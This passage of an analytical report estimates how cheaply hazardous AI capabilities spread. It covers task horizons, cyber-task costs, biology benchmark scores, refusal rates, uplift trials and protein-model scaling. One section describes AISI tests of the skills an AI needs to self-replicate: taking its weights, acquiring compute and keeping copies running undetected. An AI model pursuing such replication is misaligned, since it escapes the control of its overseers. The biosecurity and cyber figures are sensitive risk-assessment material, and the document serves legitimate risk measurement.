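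The comparisons between open and closed models are imprecise too. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's original tasks took between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models were improving in 2025. METR (2026) has since expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The last open-weight model in METR's update log, which runs to May 2026, is Kimi K2 Thinking. METR ran it through an outside hosting company, which may have lowered its score.

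Most of METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program can check, but much long work doesn't. METR's newest evaluations appear in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). They include tasks that require more judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful.

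Naam makes a similar argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using OpenAI's data on its own research work. He finds that the 80% horizon on this work is far shorter than benchmarks suggest, and that it grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If he is right, even the leading models can't yet do much of this work reliably, so cheaper models have little reliable performance to match.

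### Skills needed for self-replication

A system that copies itself to new machines and keeps running there would need several of these abilities at once. AISI tests the component skills with RepliBench, a set of simplified tasks in controlled environments. The tasks cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running.

On 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two leading models by summer 2025. The models were better at early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at installing copies and maintaining access to them. AISI considers them unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage undetected. A model with a 60% chance at each of the four stages would get through all of them only 13% of the time if the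 stages were independent.

AISI tested open and closed models but doesn't label individual ones, so readers can't sort the results by size or cost. The results show that the best models improved quickly over about two years, but not how much cheaper the skills became. Model size matters more for self-replication than for most hazards, because a self-replicating system has to obtain hardware that can run it. A small model with these skills could run on more machines than one the size of Kimi K3.

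### What extra tokens buy

A cheap model can also make up for weaker skills by working longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests of this in which models got much larger budgets than usual, with AISI allowing 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowing 1,000 turns. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks went unsolved until AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

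AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or about 5.4 percentage points each time the tokens double. If the pattern continued, reaching 60% would take about 48 times as many tokens, or 2.4 billion per attempt. If tokens became ten times cheaper, the same budget would cover only 3.3 more doublings, which would add about 18 points. Success on a hard task can therefore improve fairly slowly even when token prices fall quickly.

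Models released in November 2025 also kept improving at token budgets where older models had begun to level off. AISI cautions that its results cover only cyber tasks, and that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering.

AISI estimates that a run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, but an attacker needs an attempt that succeeds. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the token budget grows, this cost first falls because more attempts succeed, then eventually rises because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

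For example, a model that costs $85 per run and succeeds seven times in ten costs $121 per success. To match that, a model that costs $46 per run has to succeed 38% of the time, and one that costs $1.19 per run has to succeed only about 1% of the time. But if the task includes a step the model can't complete, its success rate is zero, and a lower token price won't help.

*Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, an informal LessWrong post, calculates that two runs of a Chinese model would usually be enough to match a leading American model of the time on METR's tasks. For example, a model with a 29% chance of success has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in two independent runs. But the attempts aren't independent if the model fails some tasks every time, as GPT-5 did. Failed attempts on a real network could also alert its defenders.

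METR has measured how far money can make up for ability on a harmless research task. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model, with up to $10,000 to spend per run. METR estimated that humans would start to achieve more for the same money at budgets between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so cheaper tokens alone would probably not have made them useful for the task.

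## Biological knowledge in language models

Cheap tokens let a model retry a long task, but no amount of reasoning can recover a fact the model never stored, such as the year a particular bridge opened. Specialised biology is full of such facts, and each of a model's parameters can store only a limited amount of information. This is the main reason to expect biological assistance to become cheaper more slowly than general skills.

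### Facts take up space

The best-known estimate of that limit comes from *Physics of Language Models* (2024), by Allen-Zhu and Li. They trained models on controlled sets of simple facts, such as the capital of the United States, and found that the models stored at most two bits of knowledge per parameter. (One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question.) At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. Morris and colleagues (2025) later estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, which would raise the total to about 25 billion bits.

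If the limit is fixed, better training methods may help a small model reason as well as a larger one, but they shouldn't help it hold as many facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026; a different Li) tested this prediction with 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, most of them about facts such as the founding years of institutions or the research fields of computer scientists. Among 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, a tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score.

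Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that scores rose by 0.13 points per month of release date among models of the same size, a gain that was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Combined with the effect of size, this means the number of parameters needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of about 1.3 a year, with a 95% interval from a slight rise to a 1.8-fold fall. By contrast, Puri found that the number of parameters needed for a fixed score on a general leaderboard fell about tenfold in a year.

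Li also collected developers' published scores on four common tests. The table shows the yearly gain of newer models over older ones of the same size.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Gain per year at a fixed size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 24 points |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 10 points |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 30 | 7 points |
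| Li's test | Obscure facts | 93 | 1 point |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.4 points |

Neither Li's test nor SimpleQA is about biology. Li's test also somewhat exaggerates the importance of model size, because Li dropped the questions, about 15% of the total, that a smaller reference model had answered correctly and a larger one hadn't. SimpleQA, which Li didn't design, shows the same flat trend, but with only ten models.

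Li compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning and found that extended reasoning raised the average score by only 2.3 points. By contrast, each doubling of the token budget in AISI's cyber tests added several points.

Storage limits constrain model size more than they constrain training compute. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. Li found that a model's factual knowledge depended more on its total parameters than on the number it used per token. Training compute, however, depends on the number used per token. Beam, an open-weight model from the company Reflection, has 501 billion parameters and uses 23 billion per token, so training it takes about a twentieth of the compute per token that a conventional model of the same size would need. A developer can therefore use less compute to train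 a model with a given amount of factual knowledge, but running the model still requires enough memory to hold all its parameters.

We also can't infer much from the limit about a model that covers only one subject. Suppose the knowledge in some hazardous specialty came to ten million facts of 100 bits each. At two bits per parameter, they would fit into 500 million parameters, far fewer than most current chatbots have. General models lack rare facts partly because those facts seldom appear in their training data. A small model trained mainly on biology therefore need not share a small general model's likely weakness on obscure biology.

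### Search as a substitute for memory

A model that can look up facts doesn't need to have memorized them. Li cites Mallen and colleagues (2023), who found that language models were unreliable on less popular facts but that retrieving a relevant text often fixed this. If search works as well for hazardous biology, a small model with good reasoning and an internet connection could match a much larger one, and the cost of hazardous capabilities would fall at a rate closer to the general one.

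There is some evidence that online search helps. AISI tested models up to October 2025 on designing plasmids, the small rings of DNA that biologists use in genetic engineering. The models could find the necessary sequences in online databases when given only general instructions that didn't name them. They still struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order. Their remaining difficulty was with the sort of multi-step work at which models have been improving quickly.

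Open-weight models can now do at least some DNA design work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection gave 13 of them software tools and three attempts at each of ten design tasks. Eleven solved every task at least once. The checks were entirely computational, so nobody knows whether the designs would have worked in a laboratory.

A search engine can't supply knowledge that nobody has written down, and a model has to know enough to recognise which search result answers its question. Some biology tests deliberately include questions about practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Comparing small models that have a search engine with large models that don't would directly test whether search can make up for a small model's limited knowledge. Reflection's knowledge tests don't answer this question, because every model took them without tools.

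### What the biology tests measure

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the hardest of the well-known public tests to pass by reading alone. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped write its 322 questions, many based on problems from their own experiments. The test covers methods that could be misused but leaves out overtly hazardous material. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

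WMDP, the multiple-choice test that Ren and colleagues found to track general capability closely, is more theoretical. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, tests whether a model would make a useful research assistant. Its multiple-choice questions cover laboratory protocols, DNA and protein sequences, cloning and the interpretation of figures. A high score mostly shows that a model would be useful to any biologist, because the benchmark isn't specific to weapons.

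VCT's scoring makes progress look more sudden than it is. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects all the true ones and no false ones. If a model judges each statement independently, raising its accuracy per statement from 76% to 90% would raise its score on six-statement questions from about 20% to 53%. Long tasks seem to become possible all at once for the same reason.

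Leading models have already surpassed human experts on these tests. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* tested 27 models over three years and found that the best score on the text-only part of VCT rose more than fourfold. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored twice as high as the virologists. On the full test, GPT-4o outscored 53% of individual experts, o1 outscored 89%, and o3 outscored 95%. On WMDP, o1 scored about 87%, compared with 60% for experts.

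SecureBio, a research organisation that tests AI models for biological risks, assessed a version of GPT-5.5 shortly before its release in April 2026. The model scored 52.0% on VCT, higher than every expert who had taken the test. By June, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Scores rose faster on World-Class Biology, a set of open questions that only a handful of specialists could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

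Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied item response theory to biology tests for RAND in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*. They found that many of the older tasks no longer distinguished between models and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which researchers expect to matter most for real risks.

In item response theory, the information a question gives about a model's ability is α²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of answering correctly and α is the question's discrimination. A question that a model has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives only about a fifth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of answering correctly, if both have the same discrimination. A test made up mostly of easy questions will therefore make a cheap model look nearly as good as an expensive one, and hazardous knowledge will seem to spread sooner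 than it does. How long cheap models take to match expensive ones on difficult questions matters more.

### How far open-weight models trail

SecureBio's tests allow a rough estimate of that lag. Reflection ran them on the 13 open-weight models in late 2026. The table compares these models' best result on three tests with SecureBio's result for the pre-release version of GPT-5.5. SecureBio places the human reference figures just above the typical expert.

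| Test | Subject | Human experts | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | Best open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 33% | 56.2% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | 64.7% | 61% (Beam) |
| World-Class Biology | Rare specialist knowledge | 14% | 53.2% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

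VCT is missing because the published scores aren't comparable. GPT-5.5's score of 52.0% covers questions with images, while Reflection used only the text questions from a revised version of the test. GLM-5.2 scored highest on those, with 56.4%.

The molecular biology test gives the cleanest comparison because grading it requires no judgement. GPT-5.5's score was the highest SecureBio had recorded among models that answered most of the questions. Kimi K3, released in July, scored higher, so the lag was no more than about three months.

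The open-weight lag was longer on World-Class Biology. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 56.2% on the questions it answered but refused about 16% of them, so its score would be about 47% if refusals counted as wrong. Kimi K3 reached 47% seven months later and still hasn't reached 56.2%. By then, the leading closed model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had moved much further ahead. Its odds of a correct answer were about 2.3 times Kimi K3's on World-Class Biology, though the two were almost level on molecular biology. Reflection used three open-weight models as graders, which may have been stricter or more lenient than SecureBio's graders.

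No open-weight model that Reflection tested had matched GPT-5.5's score on the pathogen test by November, which would put the lag at seven months or more. That estimate is weak because the scores differ by less than four percentage points and Reflection used a July release of the test, so the questions may have changed.

These lags of roughly three to seven months or more are similar to those for harmless skills, so they don't show that biological knowledge as a whole spreads unusually slowly. The longer lag on rare knowledge is consistent with the storage argument, but it was measured on one test of 96 questions.

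Differences among the open models only partly support the argument. Kimi K3 is the largest of them whose size is known, at 2.8 trillion parameters, and it did best on World-Class Biology. But DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 38.2%, almost the same as Beam, which has a third as many parameters.

Model size mattered even less on the pathogen test. Beam came first, a point ahead of Kimi K3. gpt-oss-120b, a model from August 2025, has less than a twentieth of Kimi K3's parameters but scored at most 12 points lower, since the lowest score of any model was 48.3%. A fairly small model can evidently hold much of what this test measures.

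Refusals can change the estimated lag far more than differences in knowledge do. Anthropic's Opus 4, from May 2025, refused more than half of the molecular biology questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. Using that score would increase the estimated lag from three months to over a year, but this would probably be a mistake because the questions Opus 4 answered may have been easier than the rest.

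For someone seeking harmful help, a model's willingness to answer matters as much as its knowledge. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested models on 542 prompts written by experts. The most cautious closed models refused nearly all the dangerous requests, while the best open-weight model refused less than half. Reflection later found higher refusal rates for a few open models, including 77% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 65% for Beam, but ten of the 13 models refused at most 36%.

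SecureBio also writes there that closed models are ahead by "around 4 months". This is apparently Epoch AI's general figure, cited in the accompanying paper, *BioTIER* (2026), so it shouldn't count as independent evidence about biology.

Testing a model as released may also miss capabilities that further training could bring out. OpenAI studied this for its open-weight models in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). Even after training meant to maximise its biological capability, gpt-oss was still less capable in this area than o3, a closed model almost four months older, and at most slightly ahead of other open models. Open models' lag behind closed ones in mid-2025 was therefore longer than that, even in this worst case.

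These findings don't show how quickly the training compute, money or model size needed to reach a fixed level of hazardous biological capability is falling. No published series appears to track any of these measures, and the lags can't be converted into a rate because the closed developers keep their training compute secret.

Beam, which scores about twice the expert reference on the pathogen test, provides a single data point. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, and training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use, so this stage took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The total was higher, perhaps much higher, because the later reinforcement learning occupied 10,500 chips for four weeks. Estimating a rate would also require an earlier model with the same score and known training compute.

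The most promising source for such a series is SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index, which combines SecureBio's test scores into one scale with the same method as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Researchers could in principle fix a level on this scale and track how much compute it took to reach each year, but they would first have to account for refusals. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers had added safeguards. Such low scores would make a given level of capability appear to require more compute, even if the newer models had more biological knowledge.

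### Training without the biology

If biological capability depends on rare facts, a developer should be able to prevent it by leaving those facts out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove text about biological threats. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. The filtered and unfiltered models had the same size and training method, so the difference came from the data, and a FLOP threshold would treat them alike.

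The filtered models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, much more than earlier safeguards could. That training still takes little compute. By the same rule of six operations per parameter per token, it needs about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 11 hours on one A100 chip at full speed. The result shows that restoring the knowledge takes more than a small amount of compute, but not how much more a well-funded developer would need. Rathi and Radford's estimates for medicine suggest that the extra compute could be very large, at least for training from scratch.

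Filtering has the same weakness as the storage argument, because filtered models could still use dangerous information that appeared in their prompt. Someone who can find the relevant papers, or whose model can search for them, can bypass much of the protection. Filtering should therefore work better for knowledge that is hard to find than for knowledge that is easy to find but hard to remember.

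Data filtering also works only if developers use it. Reflection removed personal data and sexual content from Beam's training data but postponed filtering aimed at particular harms until future models. Beam scored highest of the 13 models on the pathogen test, though one test can't establish that the missing filter was the reason for its score.

### From test scores to harm

A lower cost of reaching a given test score means a lower cost of causing harm only if the score reflects what people can do with the model. The evidence that it does is fairly strong for written work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without, and that novices with access also beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. AISI found that the odds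 of a non-expert writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times higher with a leading model than with the internet alone.

The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study still did worse than the models would have done alone. People ask the wrong questions, ignore good answers and believe bad ones. Users therefore don't benefit from all of a model's measured ability, and an increase in a model's score may not improve their performance by the same amount.

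Laboratory work adds obstacles that written tests don't include. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices carried out tasks modelled on the steps of a viral genetics workflow, some with language models and some with only the internet. Of those with the models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6% (about five people) of those without.

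So few participants succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if the models had doubled the completion rate, about ten people would have succeeded with them and five without, a difference that chance often produces. Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the individual tasks, which contain more information. They estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a small hindrance to a substantial benefit.

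The trial also used models from mid-2025. World-Class Biology scores and protocol writing have improved since, so a repeat with current models might find a larger effect, though it might not if the novices were held back by a lack of manual skill rather than knowledge. The trial rules out only a very large benefit from those earlier models.

Reflection ran a smaller study with newer models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, half of them using Beam and half using Kimi K3. They did no laboratory work. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi K3 users scored zero. The average score was 6.6 for Kimi K3 and 0.4 for Beam, but one participant accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points.

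The two models had scored one point apart on the pathogen test, so their scores did not predict this difference, which may be due to chance. Reflection concludes that neither model offers novices material help, but its design can't establish that because no group worked without AI. The one high score also deserves more weight than an average gives it, since one capable person can cause harm.

People with laboratory training may be better to study than novices, because they can already do the practical work and may lack only the specialist knowledge that models provide. In Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote much better plans for a catastrophic scenario with the model than with the internet alone, averaging 0.64 compared with 0.37, though no plan was fully viable. No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much AI helps people with laboratory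 training.

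## Models trained on biological sequences

Unlike a chatbot, a biological-sequence model takes a protein or a stretch of DNA as input and returns a score, a predicted shape or a new sequence. These outputs are mostly useful to people who already know what to do with them. More training compute does not reliably make these models more capable, although most estimates of falling costs are based on the assumption that it does.

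### How sequence models work

A protein is a chain of amino acids. There are 20 common kinds, so biologists can write any protein as a string of letters. They write DNA the same way, with four letters. A sequence model learns from millions or billions of these strings, much as a language model learns from text.

In masked training, the developer hides some of the letters in a sequence, typically 15%, and the model predicts them from the letters on both sides. Meta trained its protein model, ESM-2, this way. In next-unit training, the model predicts each letter from only the letters before it. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, used this method for its DNA model, Evo 2. Neither method requires labels describing what a sequence does. Organisms with badly damaged proteins tend to die out, so the sequences that survive carry information about which changes a protein can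 undergo and still work.

A trained model can therefore estimate the effect of a mutation by comparing two probabilities:

score = log p(mutated sequence) − log p(original sequence)

A score near zero means the model rates the mutated sequence about as plausible as the original. A strongly negative score suggests that the mutation is damaging. Biologists call this predicting "fitness", meaning how well a variant works. A next-unit model can also generate new sequences one letter at a time.

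Structure-prediction models such as AlphaFold 2 estimate the three-dimensional shape that a protein folds into. Design models propose new sequences for a purpose, and some work backwards from a shape to a sequence that should fold into it. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* notes that the categories overlap. For example, ESMFold predicts shapes with an adapted protein language model, and researchers have adapted AlphaFold 2 to predict which mutations damage human proteins.

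### Counting the compute

The rule of six operations per parameter per token also applies to sequence models:

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each training token. Predicting a token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A token here is one amino acid or one DNA letter, and it counts again each time the model trains on it.

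*Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen et al.) reports that ESM-2's training data contained about 20 billion distinct tokens and that Meta ran through them 45 times, for a total of 900 billion. Counting these repeats, training the largest version, which has 15 billion parameters, took about 6 × (15 × 10^9) × (9 × 10^11) = 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP.

Brixi, Durrant and colleagues report in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12) = 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, which matches their published estimate. That is about 28 times the figure for ESM-2. Evo 2 is above the 10^23 FLOP at which the 2023 US executive order required developers to report, and ESM-2 is below it. The estimate is approximate because it ignores the length of the passages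 the model reads at once, which also affects the number of operations.

### What extra compute buys

In 2024, Cheng and colleagues reported training more than 300 protein models to find out how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training data. The models had between 3.5 million and 10.7 billion parameters.

One study first ran into a shortage of data when it trained models on a standard set of 15 billion distinct tokens, repeated about 13 times. For models trained to predict the next unit in a sequence, increasing the size from 150 million to 3 billion parameters brought diminishing returns. For models trained to fill in masked units, the larger one overfitted, memorising the training sequences and getting worse at predicting new ones. Adding metagenomic sequences, which biologists recover from soil, seawater and other environments, raised the total to 194 billion distinct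 tokens and largely solved the problem.

With enough data, the models followed scaling laws like those for text. When the compute budget grew tenfold, the best masked model was about six times larger and trained on 1.7 times as much data, while the best next-token model was four times larger and trained on three times as much data. Prediction error fell smoothly but slowly. In masked models, it was proportional to C^(−0.034), where C is training compute, so ten times more compute reduced the error by about 7.5%.

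The researchers tested their recipe by training a 10.7-billion-parameter model with the same compute as the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2, but on fewer tokens. The larger model did better on a range of practical tasks. A better balance between model size and training data therefore improved performance without more compute, as similar changes have for chatbots.

Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, make a much stronger claim. They report that a model with 35 million parameters, after one pass through a reduced dataset, had prediction error comparable to that of ESM-2 with 15 billion parameters and xTrimoPGLM, a Chinese protein model with 100 billion. If so, most of the compute used to train the larger models did little to reduce prediction error. But prediction error depends heavily on how closely the test sequences resemble the training data,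 so comparisons between models with different training sets are unreliable.

*A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that protein models still look undertrained, even after far more training than would be optimal for text, and that further scaling could improve them substantially. Its evidence is largely that larger models make fewer errors when predicting hidden amino acids in a sequence. People use protein models for other tasks, so this improvement matters only if it makes the models more useful for those tasks.

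### Why larger models can predict worse

ProteinGym, a public benchmark, tests usefulness more directly. It collects laboratory experiments that measured the effects of many mutations on a protein, and scores a model by how closely its ranking of the mutations matches the measured one. Pascal Notin, who led the work on ProteinGym, reviewed the results in a 2025 essay, *Have We Hit the Scaling Wall for Protein Language Models?* In several families of models, performance levelled off at around 1 billion parameters and declined beyond about 5 billion.

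Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, describe the same pattern and try to explain it.

| Model family | Sizes that predict mutation effects better | Larger sizes that do worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ESM-2 | 650 million | 3 billion and 15 billion |
| xTrimoPGLM | 3 billion | 10 billion and 100 billion |
| ProGen3 | 1 billion and 3 billion | 10 billion and 46 billion |

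Meta trained the ESM-2 models on about the same number of tokens, so the 650-million-parameter model took roughly 1/23 as much compute to train as the largest one, but it made better predictions.

This happens because the models score mutations using the probabilities they assign to amino acids. At each position in a protein, the probabilities of the 20 amino acids must add up to one. A good model gives the natural amino acid a high probability, say 0.9, where the protein can't tolerate a change, and a lower one, say 0.2, where it can. Substitutions at the first position then correctly get much worse scores than substitutions at the second. A larger model reproduces natural sequences better and might assign 0.99 at both positions. Its prediction error is lower because the natural amino acid is the right answer in both places, but it now rates nearly every mutation as harmful, so its scores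 no longer show which positions matter.

For PTEN, a human protein that helps prevent cancer, a mid-sized ESM-2 model predicted the effects of mutations better than the smallest and largest versions did. In experiments, about 20% of PTEN mutations were harmful. The mid-sized model, with 150 million parameters, reproduced the split between harmful and harmless mutations, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with measured effects on cell growth. The smallest version, with 8 million parameters, gave nearly all mutations scores close to zero, while the largest gave most of them strongly negative scores. The correlation for both was below 0.3.

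Across 154 ProteinGym experiments, Hou and colleagues found that predictions were best when the model gave the natural amino acids a probability of about 0.3. Near that probability, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well. The medium-sized models did best on average because more proteins fell near it. The larger models were better at ranking the different substitutions at a single position, but no model was good at this. Most of the models' predictive power came from telling sensitive positions from tolerant ones.

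Carlin, who blogs about protein design, describes a weakness of ProteinGym. Researchers usually report one average over experiments that measure quite different things, from how tightly a protein binds to how fast a cell grows. A model could get worse on average while improving on the property a particular user needs.

More training data may also improve these models when adding parameters doesn't. *Scaling and Saturation Protein Language Models with Biological Data* describes models trained on yearly snapshots of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. Their predictions of protein function improved as the database grew, though not every year, and the researchers found no sign of a ceiling on performance.

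### Where size still helps

Scale looks more valuable for generating proteins than for judging mutations. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* introduces the ProGen3 models, which have up to 46 billion parameters. Their developers trained the largest on 1.5 trillion tokens drawn from a collection of 3.4 billion proteins. The larger models could generate proteins from a wider range of protein families.

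Hou and colleagues note that larger ProGen3 models tended to predict mutation effects better than smaller ones after fine-tuning on laboratory measurements of those effects, but worse without it. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict the measurement directly, so the high probability it assigns to the natural sequence no longer distorts its predictions.

The advantage of very large models may not be general. In *Medium-sized protein language models perform well at transfer learning on realistic datasets*, Vieira, Handojo and Wilke (2025) used models' internal representations of proteins to predict laboratory results. The very large models needed many measurements to show an advantage, and most laboratories have few.

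ESM3, a successor to ESM-2 with up to 98 billion parameters, is another case in which size and fine-tuning worked together. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, its developers, Hayes and colleagues (2025), asked models of different sizes to design proteins with a specified arrangement of atoms. Fine-tuning on examples of better and worse designs raised the share of tasks solved from 19% to 37% for a model with 7 billion parameters, and from 27% to 66% for the largest. Computer predictions determined which tasks counted as solved, so the figures don't show how many designs would have worked in a laboratory.

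For DNA, the clearest comparison is between Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo 1. Brixi and colleagues had both models continue a bacterial genome. Nearly 70% of the genes in Evo 2's version resembled known protein families, compared with 18% for Evo 1. Evo 1 took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, and Evo 2 took about 180 times as much. Evo 2 also had a new design and more varied data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of compute.

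Evo 2 is less impressive at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins. Its developers call it competitive with the best protein models that use next-unit training, while Notin's review puts it near the bottom of the ProteinGym leaderboard. Both can be true because next-unit models, which use only the letters on one side of a mutation, generally do poorly at this task. Evo 2's strength is DNA that doesn't code for proteins, which protein models can't process.

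In an independent test, *Beyond the Black Box* compared several tools on 39 variants of one human gene. AlphaMissense, an adaptation of AlphaFold 2, ranked a harmful variant above a harmless one 94% of the time, and the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 did so 71% of the time. Only 11 of the variants were harmless, so the exact figures are unreliable, but they fit the broader pattern.

### What lowers the cost instead

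In the simple model of a domain score used earlier, b is the gain from a tenfold increase in compute. When b is low, a small improvement from another source can replace a lot of compute. For predicting mutation effects, b is close to zero above a certain model size and may be negative. Suppose ten times more compute raised a model's correlation with experiments by 0.01, while a new kind of data raised it by 0.05. The new data would be worth a 100,000-fold increase in compute. If extra compute added nothing, no amount of it could replace the data, and the rate of cost decline would be meaningless.

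Valence Labs' *Tackling protein language model training* describes a model that researchers at Genentech, a biotechnology company, trained in 24 GPU hours. It predicted mutation effects about as well as a 3-billion-parameter ESM model from Meta that took over 15,000 times as many GPU hours to train. The two models appeared about two years apart, which implies that the compute needed for this performance fell more than 120-fold a year. But Meta's own 650-million-parameter model had already done better than the 3-billion one with about a fifth of the compute. Using the smaller model as the baseline reduces the rate to about 55-fold a year, slightly above the 2× to 50× range for general capability. A single pair of models isn't good evidence that the compute needed for protein models is falling unusually fast.

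*Protein Language Models*, which introduced a smaller and cheaper model called AMPLIFY, questions the rationale for scaling. Sequence databases contain errors and reflect which organisms biologists happened to sequence, whereas scaling up assumes that they accurately reflect which proteins function well. AMPLIFY's developers found that cleaner data improved predictions considerably.

An evolutionary alignment lines up related proteins from many species so that matching positions share a column. A column that hardly varies probably marks a position where changes harm the protein. EVE, a small model trained on the alignment of one protein family at a time, uses this information directly. Hou and colleagues looked at the tenth of positions where each model was most confident in the natural amino acid. On average, 12.8 of the 19 possible substitutions were harmful at the positions selected using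 EVE, compared with 9.0 for the largest ESM-2 model. Where the models were least confident, the figures were 1.6 for EVE and 3.9 for ESM-2. EVE therefore separated sensitive positions from tolerant ones much better, without a large general training run.

Structural data also helps, because a mutation buried inside a protein is more likely to destabilise it than one on the surface. ProSST, which uses a protein's shape as well as its sequence, has ranked first on ProteinGym and performs best at only about 110 million parameters. Notin found that even simple methods that combine shapes with alignments beat sequence models with billions of parameters.

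Experimentally determined protein structures are much scarcer than protein sequences. Epoch AI counted about 7 billion protein sequences in public databases in early 2024, but only 213,000 experimental structures. The collection of experimental structures was growing by 6.5% a year, compared with 31% for the main DNA database. Predicted structures are plentiful, with 214 million in AlphaFold's database alone, but models trained on them can learn the errors of the model that predicted them.

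Measurements of what proteins do are also scarce. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (2025), a longer account of the work with yearly database snapshots, argues that harder biological tasks need more richly labelled data. Each label requires an experiment. A laboratory that can run thousands of measurements may therefore have a greater advantage than one with a larger computing budget, and falling chip prices won't remove that advantage.

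Better design methods can also improve the results from an existing model. Brixi and colleagues used Evo 2 to design DNA while controlling which parts would be accessible to the cell's machinery. They generated many short continuations of a sequence with Evo 2, used two other models to predict how each would behave in a cell, and kept the best. The designs improved steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computation spent on this search, with no further training of Evo 2. In later laboratory tests, designs in mouse cells closely matched the intended patterns. In a harder task, making DNA that behaved differently in two kinds of human cell, 4 of 24 designs showed a more than twofold difference.

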